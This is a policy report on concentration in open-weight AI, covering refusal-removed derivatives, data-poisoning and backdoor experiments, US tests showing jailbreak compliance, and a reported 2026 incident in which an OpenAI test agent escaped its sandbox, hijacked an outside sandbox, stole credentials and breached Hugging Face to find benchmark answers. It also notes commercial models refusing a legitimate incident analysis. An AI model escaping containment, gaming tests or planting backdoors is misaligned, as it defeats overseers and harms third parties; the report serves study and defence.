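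For language models, the usual concern is altered versions that refuse fewer requests. 10a Labs counted 3,471 of these on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, along with 8,164 repackaged copies. At least 1,055 accounts made the altered versions, not counting the copies. Of those accounts, 61 percent published only one, while 22 accounts made 31 percent of the altered versions. 10a Labs also cites an earlier count of 8,608 altered models, 60 percent of which came from 5 percent of producers.

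Repackaging is far more concentrated than altering the models. Three accounts made 52 percent of the copies, and the largest alone made 36 percent. Based on the shares of the five largest accounts, the HHI for copies is between 0.14 and 0.15, about what seven equal accounts would produce. Competition authorities would call that moderately concentrated. Repackagers are therefore easier to influence than the people who alter the models. At least one of the three largest accounts was not seeking out altered models, which made up only 6 percent of its conversions.

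The available evidence suggests that removing models has achieved little so far. One of the three accounts, which had made 936 copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data. 10a Labs reports that versions of those models remain available elsewhere, but not how many survived or whether total downloads fell. Anyone could make new copies, since converting a small model costs less than a dollar in computing.

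Ordinary software has the same problem. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source*, the security company ThreatBook took one of its own open-source tools off GitHub around the end of November 2026 because attackers had used it to automate break-ins. People had already made more than 1,300 copies, and independent copies stayed online.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identifies 11,598 altered models among more than 700,000 language models on the Hugging Face hub. Hugging Face had not acted against most of them. Only 16.5 percent carried its warning that they were not for all audiences, and models with the warning can still be downloaded.

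These totals are uncertain because 10a Labs sorted the results with a language model, without having people check its accuracy, and counted pages on the hub, so the same weights can appear several times. An altered model is also not proof of misuse, since novelists and security researchers can have good reasons to want a model that refuses less. Among 1,643 programs on GitHub built to use such models, 10a Labs judged a quarter to be openly malicious and the rest to have possible legitimate uses. Many were general-purpose chatbots.

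### How long closed models delay access

Closed models' safeguards keep a dangerous capability from the public only until an open-weight model has it too. Epoch AI, a research institute, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. On its index, which combines many tests, the gap averaged 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Hugging Face gives a range of two to five months, and Mozilla estimates 4.4 months.

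The gap is probably wider in hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind in that area, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the leading open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on its index of hacking ability. If a closed model first became able to help with an attack in January, an open-weight model could probably do the same between May and August.

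The wait may be longer in practice, because someone has to weaken the open-weight model's refusals and find a computer to run it on. Renting enough processors for a model as large as Kimi K3 costs about $860 a day, too much for most teenagers but not for a criminal organisation. The wait may also be shorter, because closed safeguards can fail before an open-weight model catches up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may study open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

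*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that a ban on publishing weights would block only one way of weakening a model's refusals, since customers can fine-tune many closed models too. But the companies that serve those models can reject fine-tuning jobs that would do this.

A delay of a few months still helps if defenders use it. A software company with early access to a powerful closed model can look for flaws in its own products and fix them before attackers have a tool as good. But four months is short for hospitals and small businesses that are slow to install updates, and far too short to develop and distribute a new vaccine.

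Whether the delay will last is uncertain. Epoch AI had put the gap at three months in October 2025, so by its measure the gap has grown slightly. Mozilla's figures point the other way. In its data the length of tasks that open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. A lag of 4.4 months is 0.8 of a doubling at the closed models' pace, and open-weight models gain about 0.075 of a doubling on them each month:

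0.8 / (1/3.9 − 1/5.5) = 10.7 months

If both rates held, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months. That exact timing is unlikely, because the rates come from few models and many open-weight developers learn from what closed developers do first. But a policy that assumes a fixed four-month lag could be badly wrong within a year.

Open-weight developers could lengthen the delay between closed and open-weight models by holding back their most capable models, but one company doing so alone would probably achieve little. The delay depends on the best open-weight model available, whoever made it. Mozilla reports that on one widely used index in September 2026, closed models held the top four places and open-weight models the next four. If the leading open-weight developer had waited, users could probably have turned to a slightly weaker open-weight model.

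### What openness gives defenders

Restricting open-weight models would also harm safety in some ways. Tse and colleagues explain that security teams run these models on their own machines to find flaws and respond to attacks. That way, they don't have to send details of an unfixed weakness to an outside company, and no provider can cut them off during an emergency.

Much of the research on safeguards also depends on open weights. O'Brien and colleagues used Meta's Llama to write their keyword list and adapted another open-weight model to sort the flagged documents. They published their own models so that others could study them.

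The case for openness is stronger in computer security than in biology. A security team can use a model to find a flaw and then fix it, so the same ability helps both attackers and defenders. Biological threats have fewer quick fixes, and knowing how someone might make a pathogen more dangerous gives a hospital little protection. Filtering would also do the most harm to legitimate users in computer security.

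The fairest way to judge a release is by its marginal risk, which is how much harm it makes possible beyond what people could already do with existing models, search engines and textbooks. A model that can explain a dangerous procedure adds little risk if several others already can. OpenAI found that on most biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues expected releasing gpt-oss to add a small amount of biological capability. They had not fine-tuned the rival models in the same way as gpt-oss, so they may have overstated the difference.

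The weakness of this standard is that small increases in risk can add up. Suppose a test score of 60 marks real danger and the best open-weight model scores 45. Five releases that each add 3 points would reach 60, though every developer could truthfully report a small marginal risk. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend considering absolute risk too.

Having more producers makes the problem worse. As more developers reach the same level, each release adds less to what people can already do, so it is easier to justify, and the chance that at least one developer publishes an unsafe model goes up. A shared limit, at which every developer would stop or add safeguards whatever the others had released, would avoid both problems. Tse and colleagues found that nobody had yet set such limits specifically for open-weight models.

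## What experiments and incidents show about shared dependence

Concentration can cause harm even when nobody misuses a model, because a single fault in a shared base model, hub or tool can affect all the products that depend on it at once. The evidence on base models comes mostly from laboratory experiments, while the evidence on hubs and tools includes two serious security incidents in 2026.

### When sharing a better model leaves everyone worse off

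Suppose ten companies each build a product on an open-weight model, and each model has a 5 percent chance of a serious hidden flaw. If every company uses a different model, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one product is flawed, but only about one chance in ten trillion that all ten are. If they share a model, the chance of any flaw falls to 5 percent, but a flaw affects all ten products. The average number of flawed products is the same either way. Sharing a model makes failures rarer, but when one happens, customers have no working product to switch to.

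Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, compare this risk to that of a uniform crop, which one pathogen can destroy. They prove that sharing an algorithm can do harm even when nothing unexpected happens. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the applicants with either its own evaluator or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked applicant still available.

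In a simplified example, one applicant is worth 10 to either firm and the others are worth nothing. A firm's own evaluator ranks the strong applicant first 60 percent of the time, and the algorithm does so 80 percent of the time. Otherwise, each ranks that applicant last. The table gives a firm's average gain.

| The firm's choice | Other firm uses its own evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
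|---|---|---|
| Own evaluator | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Shared algorithm | 5.6 | 4.0 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it and gain 4.0 each. They would have gained 4.2 each with their own evaluators. Two independent evaluators both miss the strong applicant 16 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.4), while two firms using the same list both miss the applicant 20 percent of the time.

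Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that for any level of human accuracy, some more accurate algorithm creates this trap. The proof assumes that when two independent rankings disagree about the best applicant, a ranking's first choice is better on average than its second, and that a firm hiring second does better when its rival's ranking is less accurate. A sufficiently accurate algorithm avoids the trap. In the example, one that was right 85 percent of the time would leave both firms better off.

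Later work disagrees about how much this matters. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that the risk to overall welfare does not seem grave. It leaves the question open for other models of monoculture.

Total welfare can also hide harm to individuals. If ten lenders each wrongly refuse 10 percent of the same 1,000 creditworthy applicants and their mistakes are independent, almost nobody is refused by all ten. If they all use one model, all ten refuse the same 100 people. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) calls this pattern outcome homogenization.

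The hiring result applies best to products that choose among the same people or things, such as screening tools. Two companies that sell chatbots built on the same base model are not competing for one applicant, so each may gain from using the better model. But independent mistakes also matter when one model checks another's work. A company that uses one Qwen derivative to write code and another to review it may get less protection than it expects, because both could overlook the same errors.

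### How a base model could acquire a hidden flaw

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Someone can plant one by adding poisoned examples to the training data. Developers collect much of that data from the public web, where anyone can publish.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many poisoned documents an attacker would need. They trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing in 100, 250 or 500 documents that paired a trigger with gibberish. At every size, 250 documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise, but 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text.

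Researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. If the number of poisoned documents needed is constant, training on more clean text gives no protection. A popular base model would then be an attractive target, because one successful attack could reach everyone who builds on it.

Whether a backdoor would survive in derivatives is less certain. Souly and colleagues gave other models a backdoor that switched them from English to German, then continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. Most people who fine-tune a model use far less data than its developer used to train it, so some of a backdoor would probably remain, but the experiment did not test derivatives of a base model.

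People who make derivatives can also introduce backdoors by fine-tuning on a dataset that someone else has poisoned. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can make such an attack stronger. They told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, none containing any German, for a user called Michael. A fresh copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. The team then added to the training data 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. The resulting model answered in German for 72 percent of prompts that mentioned Michael and for none of the others.

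Clarke and colleagues argue that every poisoned example has two features, the number task and the name Michael, and that training can link German to either one. Trained on the poisoned lists alone, the model mostly links German to the number task, so it behaves normally in ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the same task without the German influence, so the name becomes the better predictor of that influence. When the team removed the name from the poisoned examples, the effect disappeared.

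The team found the same pattern with more worrying behaviour. The training examples showed an assistant cheating on a task to get a good score, after an instruction that asked it only to pass the grading script. A model fine-tuned on these examples alone gave harmful or hostile answers to 6.7 percent of unrelated questions under that instruction, about the same as before training. When the cheating examples made up a fifth of the data and the rest was clean, the rate rose to 15.7 percent. The rate did not change under an ordinary instruction.

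Someone who downloads a dataset, tests it by training on it alone and finds nothing wrong could therefore create a backdoor by adding their own clean examples. Unrelated instruction data did not have this effect. The result also helps explain why Souly and colleagues' attacks on fine-tuning data worked so reliably. They matched each poisoned example, in which the trigger led Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer a harmful question, with a clean one in which the model refused, so their data always contained the contrast that Clarke and colleagues found so important.

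The models that the two teams trained all had 13 billion parameters or fewer, so the results are better evidence about the small models that most people download than about the most capable systems.

### Traits that pass between models with the same base

Fine-tuners often train on text written by another model. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that such text can pass on a trait that no reader would notice, an effect they named subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains more than numbers, then fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than it did before fine-tuning.

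According to Clarke and colleagues, the 2025 work found that the teacher and student must start from the same trained model. Concentration affects how often two models meet this condition. The HHI is also the probability that two items picked at random belong to the same producer, so an HHI of about 0.5 for new language-model derivatives means that roughly half of all pairs trace back to the same developer. But the pair must share a specific model, and Qwen comes in many sizes and versions. Across the whole hub, two fine-tunes picked at random have the same immediate parent only 0.7 percent of the time. For popular language models, the chance of sharing a starting model probably lies between these two figures. It is higher when people use a Qwen model to write training data for another Qwen model.

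The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, the most common way of training an adapter, to fine-tune students based on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B on 10,000 number sequences each. The trait transferred best with medium-sized adapters and disappeared when the team retrained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. With Qwen's default prompt in both training and testing, a student named the wolf in up to 50.4 percent of answers, compared with 8.9 percent before training. With no prompt in testing, the same student named it in 12.9 percent. The team found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1.

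Adapters are very common among derivatives, so a weakness limited to adapters would still affect many models. But a preference for wolves that fades when the instructions change is much less serious than a dangerous trait spreading unnoticed through the hub. The poisoning results are more worrying because they don't depend on a shared base. Clarke and colleagues obtained the same strengthening effect with old-fashioned bird names taken from a book, without a teacher model. With 600 archaic names and 20,000 modern ones, Qwen3-8B answered 71.9 percent of prompts mentioning Michael in a nineteenth-century style.

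### US government tests of Chinese models

A widely used model may have unintentional weaknesses as well as the planted flaws that poisoning experiments cover. Testing the model once can inform everyone who builds on it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, has tested several Chinese open-weight models.

CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025. It compared R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with four American models on 19 benchmarks, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. NIST (2025) reports that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when a common jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's refusals) was used, compared with 8 percent for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated inaccurate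 or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did.

The jailbreak result matters most to companies that offer a model to the public, since a stranger's prompt could make their product produce output it should refuse. It matters less for deliberate misuse, because anyone who downloads a model can remove its refusals. Companies can also add their own filters, which tests of the model alone don't measure.

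CAISI's findings warrant caution because its work serves a policy of assessing foreign AI while securing American leadership, as Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* explains, and because the evaluators called the findings preliminary and limited to the areas they tested. Small differences in method can't explain the gap between 94 and 8 percent, but a different jailbreak could produce quite different results.

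Later evaluations focused more on capability. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, from November 2025, found that Moonshot's model was the most capable from a Chinese developer at its release but trailed the leading American models. In April 2026, DeepSeek V4 became the most capable Chinese model tested, about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. That is twice the average gap Epoch AI found between the best open-weight and closed models, but Epoch AI used a different index and included open-weight models from any developer.

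In NIST's evaluation, V4 scored 74 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81 percent on SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming test. On a private programming test that CAISI built, V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. Public tests can overstate a model's ability if its training data included similar problems. Developers who all choose a base model from the same public scores could therefore make the same mistake.

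However, these evaluations cover the wrong developers for judging shared dependence, because almost nobody builds derivatives of DeepSeek's or Moonshot's models. Most new language-model derivatives start from Alibaba's Qwen, so a weakness in a small Qwen model would affect far more products than the same weakness in DeepSeek V4.

### The breach of Hugging Face

Nearly everyone who works with open-weight models depends on Hugging Face. In July 2026, an AI agent running on OpenAI models broke into the company's internal systems without being told to.

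OpenAI (2026) reports that it was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype, and OpenAI had reduced their refusals for the test. They were supposed to have no direct internet access, but they found a previously unknown weakness in Artifactory, the software through which they could install packages, and used it to reach the internet. They then looked for the test's answers on Hugging Face.

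The agent next took over an outside sandbox, a space for running code, and attacked from there. A customer of the cloud company Modal had left the sandbox unsecured. The agent uploaded a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's processing system run the agent's code. From that system, it collected passwords and access keys and moved into several internal clusters. The recovered record of the attack covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to the Hugging Face timeline quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

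The agent reached far more than it used. Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agent accessed was five datasets apparently connected to the benchmark and some records of search queries. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models and says the company checked its published software and found it clean. These are the company's own findings, though it worked with outside forensic specialists.

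Hugging Face detected the attack with software that uses language models to sort security alerts. It closed the two weaknesses, replaced the stolen keys and rebuilt the affected machines. Mexico Business News' *OpenAI AI Breached Four More Online Services* reports that the agent was inside the company's systems for about three days before Hugging Face detected it, and that Hugging Face had to rebuild roughly a third of its infrastructure. OpenAI shut down and encrypted the prototype.

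An attacker who wanted to spread harm could have used the same access to try to alter popular model files. Many programs download models from the hub automatically, so a tampered file could have reached thousands of systems within hours. The agent also had a foothold in Hugging Face's internal source code systems, which an attacker could use to change the software the company publishes. The damage was limited largely because the agent was looking for test answers.

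Hugging Face's response depended on having more than one kind of model available. It first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked requests containing real attack commands. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The team switched to Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company. If every capable model had been closed and had similar safeguards, the analysis would have taken much longer.

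### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program use models from many companies through one interface. Programmers install it 15 to 20 million times a week from PyPI, the main index of Python packages. On 24 March 2026 attackers published two versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, that stole passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets from the computers that installed them.

The attackers got in through another shared tool, the security scanner Trivy. LiteLLM's release system always fetched and ran the latest version of Trivy. All the steps of the release system shared one environment, so a compromised copy of Trivy could read the keys for publishing LiteLLM (Dholakia and Jaff, *Security Townhall Updates*, 2026). *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (Datadog Security Labs, 2026) traces the attack to a wider campaign that started with Trivy on 19 March and reached another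 package, Telnyx, on 27 March.

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists more than 119,000 downloads of the bad LiteLLM versions before PyPI quarantined them, 2 hours and 32 minutes after the upload. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) puts the exposure at about 40 minutes. PyPI imposed the quarantine, so its figure is probably more accurate. LiteLLM itself advised anyone who had installed the package before 16:00 UTC, which was more than five hours after the upload, to check their systems.

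Many of those affected may never have chosen LiteLLM. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend on it, and 88 percent of them allowed the compromised versions. People using LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made installation, were safe because the image specifies exact package versions. The malicious code was never in LiteLLM's public source code, so reviewing the source would not have revealed it.

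PyPI and the maintainers deleted the bad versions, replaced the stolen keys and paused releases. LiteLLM hired Google's security company Mandiant to investigate and published a clean version, 1.83.0, by 30 March. Each affected user still had to change their own stolen secrets.

### Whether one fix can serve everyone

Defenders of shared tools argue that more people examine a popular component and that one correction can help all its users. The LiteLLM and Telnyx incidents partly support this argument, though two cases prove little. PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM, including one from FutureSearch (2026), a company that used the package. The first arrived 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. For Telnyx, the first report took 1 hour and 45 minutes, and the quarantine took over an hour longer than LiteLLM's. But LiteLLM's popularity also led to tens of thousands of downloads before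 anyone could act.

Automatic updates spread faults and fixes equally fast. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 percent of LiteLLM installations didn't specify a version and so fetched the newest. Those users received the malware within minutes and would also receive a correction quickly. Users who had specified an older version were safe, but they have to update it themselves when it turns out to have a flaw. PyPI suggests waiting about three days before installing a new release, except for security updates. That delay would have avoided both bad releases, as long as security researchers and less cautious users still found the problems during the wait.

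Extra users are less helpful for finding a backdoor in a model. Programmers can read source code or compare a package with its public code, as LiteLLM's team did for its earlier releases. Nobody can read a model's weights in that way, and a model with a backdoor behaves normally until someone uses the trigger. When developers keep their training data secret, outsiders also can't search it for poisoned documents. A popular model's users are therefore better at finding visible faults, such as weak refusals, than deliberately hidden ones.

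Corrections also spread less easily through models than through software. Correcting a base model doesn't fix its existing fine-tunes, so each maker would have to train again. Retraining is cheap, but the maker must still have the data and care enough to do it. Quantized copies are easier to replace because anyone can convert the corrected model. Users can load an existing adapter with a corrected base of the same design, but the adapter may work less well because its maker trained it to fit the old weights.

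If half of all makers update their models after the base model is corrected, the correction reaches half of the models made directly from the base. It reaches only a quarter of those made from a direct derivative, because two makers in a row have to act. Most family trees are shallow, which helps, but half of the direct derivatives would still keep the flaw, and their users might not know which base model theirs came from. Hugging Face can trace descendants whose uploaders named a parent and could warn visitors to their pages, but the warning would miss undeclared descendants and anyone who already has the file.

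## What laws, licences and hub rules can reach

When a developer corrects a base model, nobody has to pass the correction on. Legal duties could change that, but nearly all the rules in force by December 2026 apply to large companies that train models. Many of those rules do not cover the companies whose weights people download most.

### The European Union's duties for producers

The EU's AI Act covers anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), the developer who uploads a model to a hub, rather than the hub itself, is the provider, the Act's word for a producer with legal duties. The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, images or video.

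Since August 2025, providers have had to keep technical documentation for regulators and give companies that build on their models the information they need. They must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and architecture public, have to meet only the copyright and summary requirements.

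The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of these models must test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, though protecting the weights from theft does little once anyone can download them. A developer can also lose the exemption by putting commercial conditions in its licence, as Moonshot probably has with its terms for Kimi K3.

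Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a provider to withdraw or recall a model. That works for a closed model, which its developer can switch off, but a recall cannot remove weights from other people's computers.

The table converts the main legal thresholds into money and model size. It uses the same assumptions as the earlier cost estimates.

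| Training operations | What the threshold triggers | Computing cost | Active parameters needed, with 25 trillion training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | EU duties for general-purpose models | $139,000 | 0.67 billion |
| 10²⁵ | EU duties for systemic risk | $14 million | 67 billion |
| 10²⁶ | State laws in California and New York | $139 million | 667 billion |

Many large open-weight models fall between the two European thresholds. Nemotron 3 Super took about 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss-120b gives 2.1 million processor-hours of training, or about 3 × 10²⁴ operations at the same processor speed. Later stages of training add to these totals, but each model would need several times as much computing to reach the upper threshold of 10²⁵.

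Many of the small models that account for most downloads fall below the lowest threshold in the rules for general-purpose models, and some, such as BERT, don't generate text. Their makers have no duties under those rules, no matter how many products depend on the models.

### American state laws and the White House accord

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act has the same thresholds and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

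Illinois's SB 315, a similar law for large frontier developers, also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits, which begin in 2028.

The state laws were written with closed models in mind and barely apply to open-weight ones. OpenAI has to publish a framework because of its largest GPT models, but gpt-oss-120b took about 3 percent of the computing that would make it a frontier model. A company could release many models of that size without any of them counting as a frontier model.

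The US federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. None of the six companies is Chinese or European.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

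Most people who fine-tune a model have no duties as providers. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only in exceptional cases, when the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Even then, their duties cover only the modification.

Nemotron 3 Super shows how high that bar is. A third of its training computing is:

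1.8 × 10²⁴ / 3 = 6 × 10²³ operations

Fine-tuning its 12 billion active parameters on 100 million tokens takes:

6 × 12 billion × 100 million = 7.2 × 10¹⁸ operations

That is about 1/83,000 of the threshold. To cross it, a modifier would have to train on 8.3 trillion tokens, which would cost about $830,000.

The threshold changes if the modifier doesn't know how much computing the original model took and cannot estimate it. Freshfields, a law firm, explains that the threshold is then a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. If Nvidia had kept Nemotron's figures secret, the threshold would be 3.3 × 10²² operations, or about $46,000 of computing. Modifiers can therefore acquire duties after much less computing when the original producer keeps its figures secret.

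Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that the rule treats any further training by the original provider as part of the same model's life cycle, however much computing it takes. The Swiss consortium used about 8.4 × 10²³ operations to update its own model, Apertus. If an outside company had used that much computing to train Nemotron 3 Super further, it would have become a provider.

A company can also take on these duties by building a model into a product and selling it in the EU, if the model's original developer has explicitly excluded that market. Otherwise the original developer remains responsible, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Meta's terms for Llama 4 withheld rights to its multimodal models from people and companies based in the EU, so a European business that used them anyway would have faced a licence problem and possible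 duties as a provider.

In principle, a modification that uses little compute could still count. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which the Commission assesses case by case. The Commission presumes such a change when a modification reaches the one-third threshold, and it expects few current modifications to do so.

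The amount of computing used is a poor guide to which modifications matter most for safety, because removing a model's refusals or restoring filtered knowledge can cost less than $100. The rule does make oversight manageable, though, since Qwen alone has far more derivatives than any regulator could examine. Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10²³ operations when the guidelines came out, with another 126 possible cases, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

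### Which producers each instrument binds

The ten producers below are the nine in Lambert and Brand's comparison of leading language-model developers, plus Google.

| Producer | EU AI Act | State laws on frontier models | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Yes | Unclear | No |
| DeepSeek | Yes | Probably not | No |
| MiniMax | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Moonshot | Yes | Probably not | No |
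| Z.ai | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Google | Yes | Largest models only | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Largest models only | Yes |
| Nvidia | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Largest models only | Yes |
| Mistral | Yes | Probably not | No |

Alibaba and Nvidia far exceed the revenue threshold in the state laws, but neither is known to have trained a model with 10²⁶ operations. The other four Chinese companies are much smaller. Mistral's cluster of 4,000 processors would need about two years to perform 10²⁶ operations at the speed assumed above. Newer chips could shorten that considerably, so this may change soon.

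The AI Act can apply to a developer and still be hard to enforce. The Commission can fine Google or Meta, which have offices and customers in Europe. A Chinese start-up that publishes weights on an American hub and sells nothing in Europe has less to lose by ignoring the law.

The accord does not cover most downloads. American developers had 35 percent of cumulative language-model downloads by March 2026, so at least 65 percent fall outside it, and the share is higher because some American companies did not sign. In Longpre and colleagues' broader count, American organisations had 15.8 percent, so at least 84 percent fall outside. Many of those downloads are of models from individuals and online groups, which no agreement among companies would cover.

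The state laws may cover almost no open-weight downloads at all, because they apply to models larger than nearly anything published so far.

### The American debate over Chinese models

In July 2026, officials in Washington were considering procurement restrictions and cybersecurity warnings for Chinese open-weight models, and the Commerce Department had earlier looked at putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). The case of Zhipu, which operates abroad as Z.ai, suggests that a listing would not block American access to the laboratories' technology, although the article presents it as a way to do so. Zhipu is already on the list, which mainly restricts what others may export to a company, and Hugging Face still used its GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in.

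The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party make the most detailed case against Chinese open-weight models in a joint report published on 20 November. The committees, chaired by Republicans Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, had questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the companies used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

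The chairmen compare the models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen argue that a model is even harder to trace, since people can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. They also accuse Chinese developers of copying American models by collecting their outputs through fake accounts, and warn that developers who now give models away may charge for them later.

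Their argument about tracing is strong, because the hub's family trees miss every derivative whose uploader doesn't name a parent model. The comparison with Huawei is weaker, because a carrier depends on the manufacturer for repairs and updates, while a company that has downloaded a model can keep running it whatever happens to the developer. The model could still contain a hidden flaw, but that is also true of American models.

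Their security argument also applies to open weights in general, because an American developer would create the same danger by publishing the weights of an equally capable model. The chairmen cite an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. They conclude that nobody can still assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in hacking. But a five-month lag is within the range that Britain's AI Security Institute had already measured for open-weight models.

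Companies defend their use of Chinese models by pointing to cost and control. Airbnb runs its customer service agent on Qwen, but says most of its AI relies on American models and that it uses Chinese ones through approved American providers, according to the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞. Running the weights in the United States keeps customers' data away from the Chinese developer. China's embassy in Washington objects to what it calls the politicisation of trade and technology.

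Others doubt that a ban could work. Slashdot quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, who thinks the government could stop its agencies and contractors from using Chinese models but calls a ban on the models themselves impossible. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) mainly argues that developers lose control of a model when they publish it, so controls have to act before publication.

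In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide. No agency could shut off Qwen's open weights this way, because people can run their own copies. The episode also gave foreign governments and companies a reason to want weights they can run themselves.

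By late November the United States had not banned Chinese open-weight models. As of mid-October it had put no developer on the Entity List for distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that rules issued in November restrict remote access to advanced American chips. These rules affect the training of future models but not weights that are already published, and Meituan has already trained a very large model without Nvidia's chips.

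The government is considering disclosure instead. Under a plan that the Treasury and the White House science office have discussed, American companies would have to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) describes the plan as a "name and shame" campaign that would avoid new restrictions. Such a rule could reveal some private deployment, which download counts can't show and which is the largest gap in the public record. It would reveal more if companies had to name every base model they use, including those from outside China.

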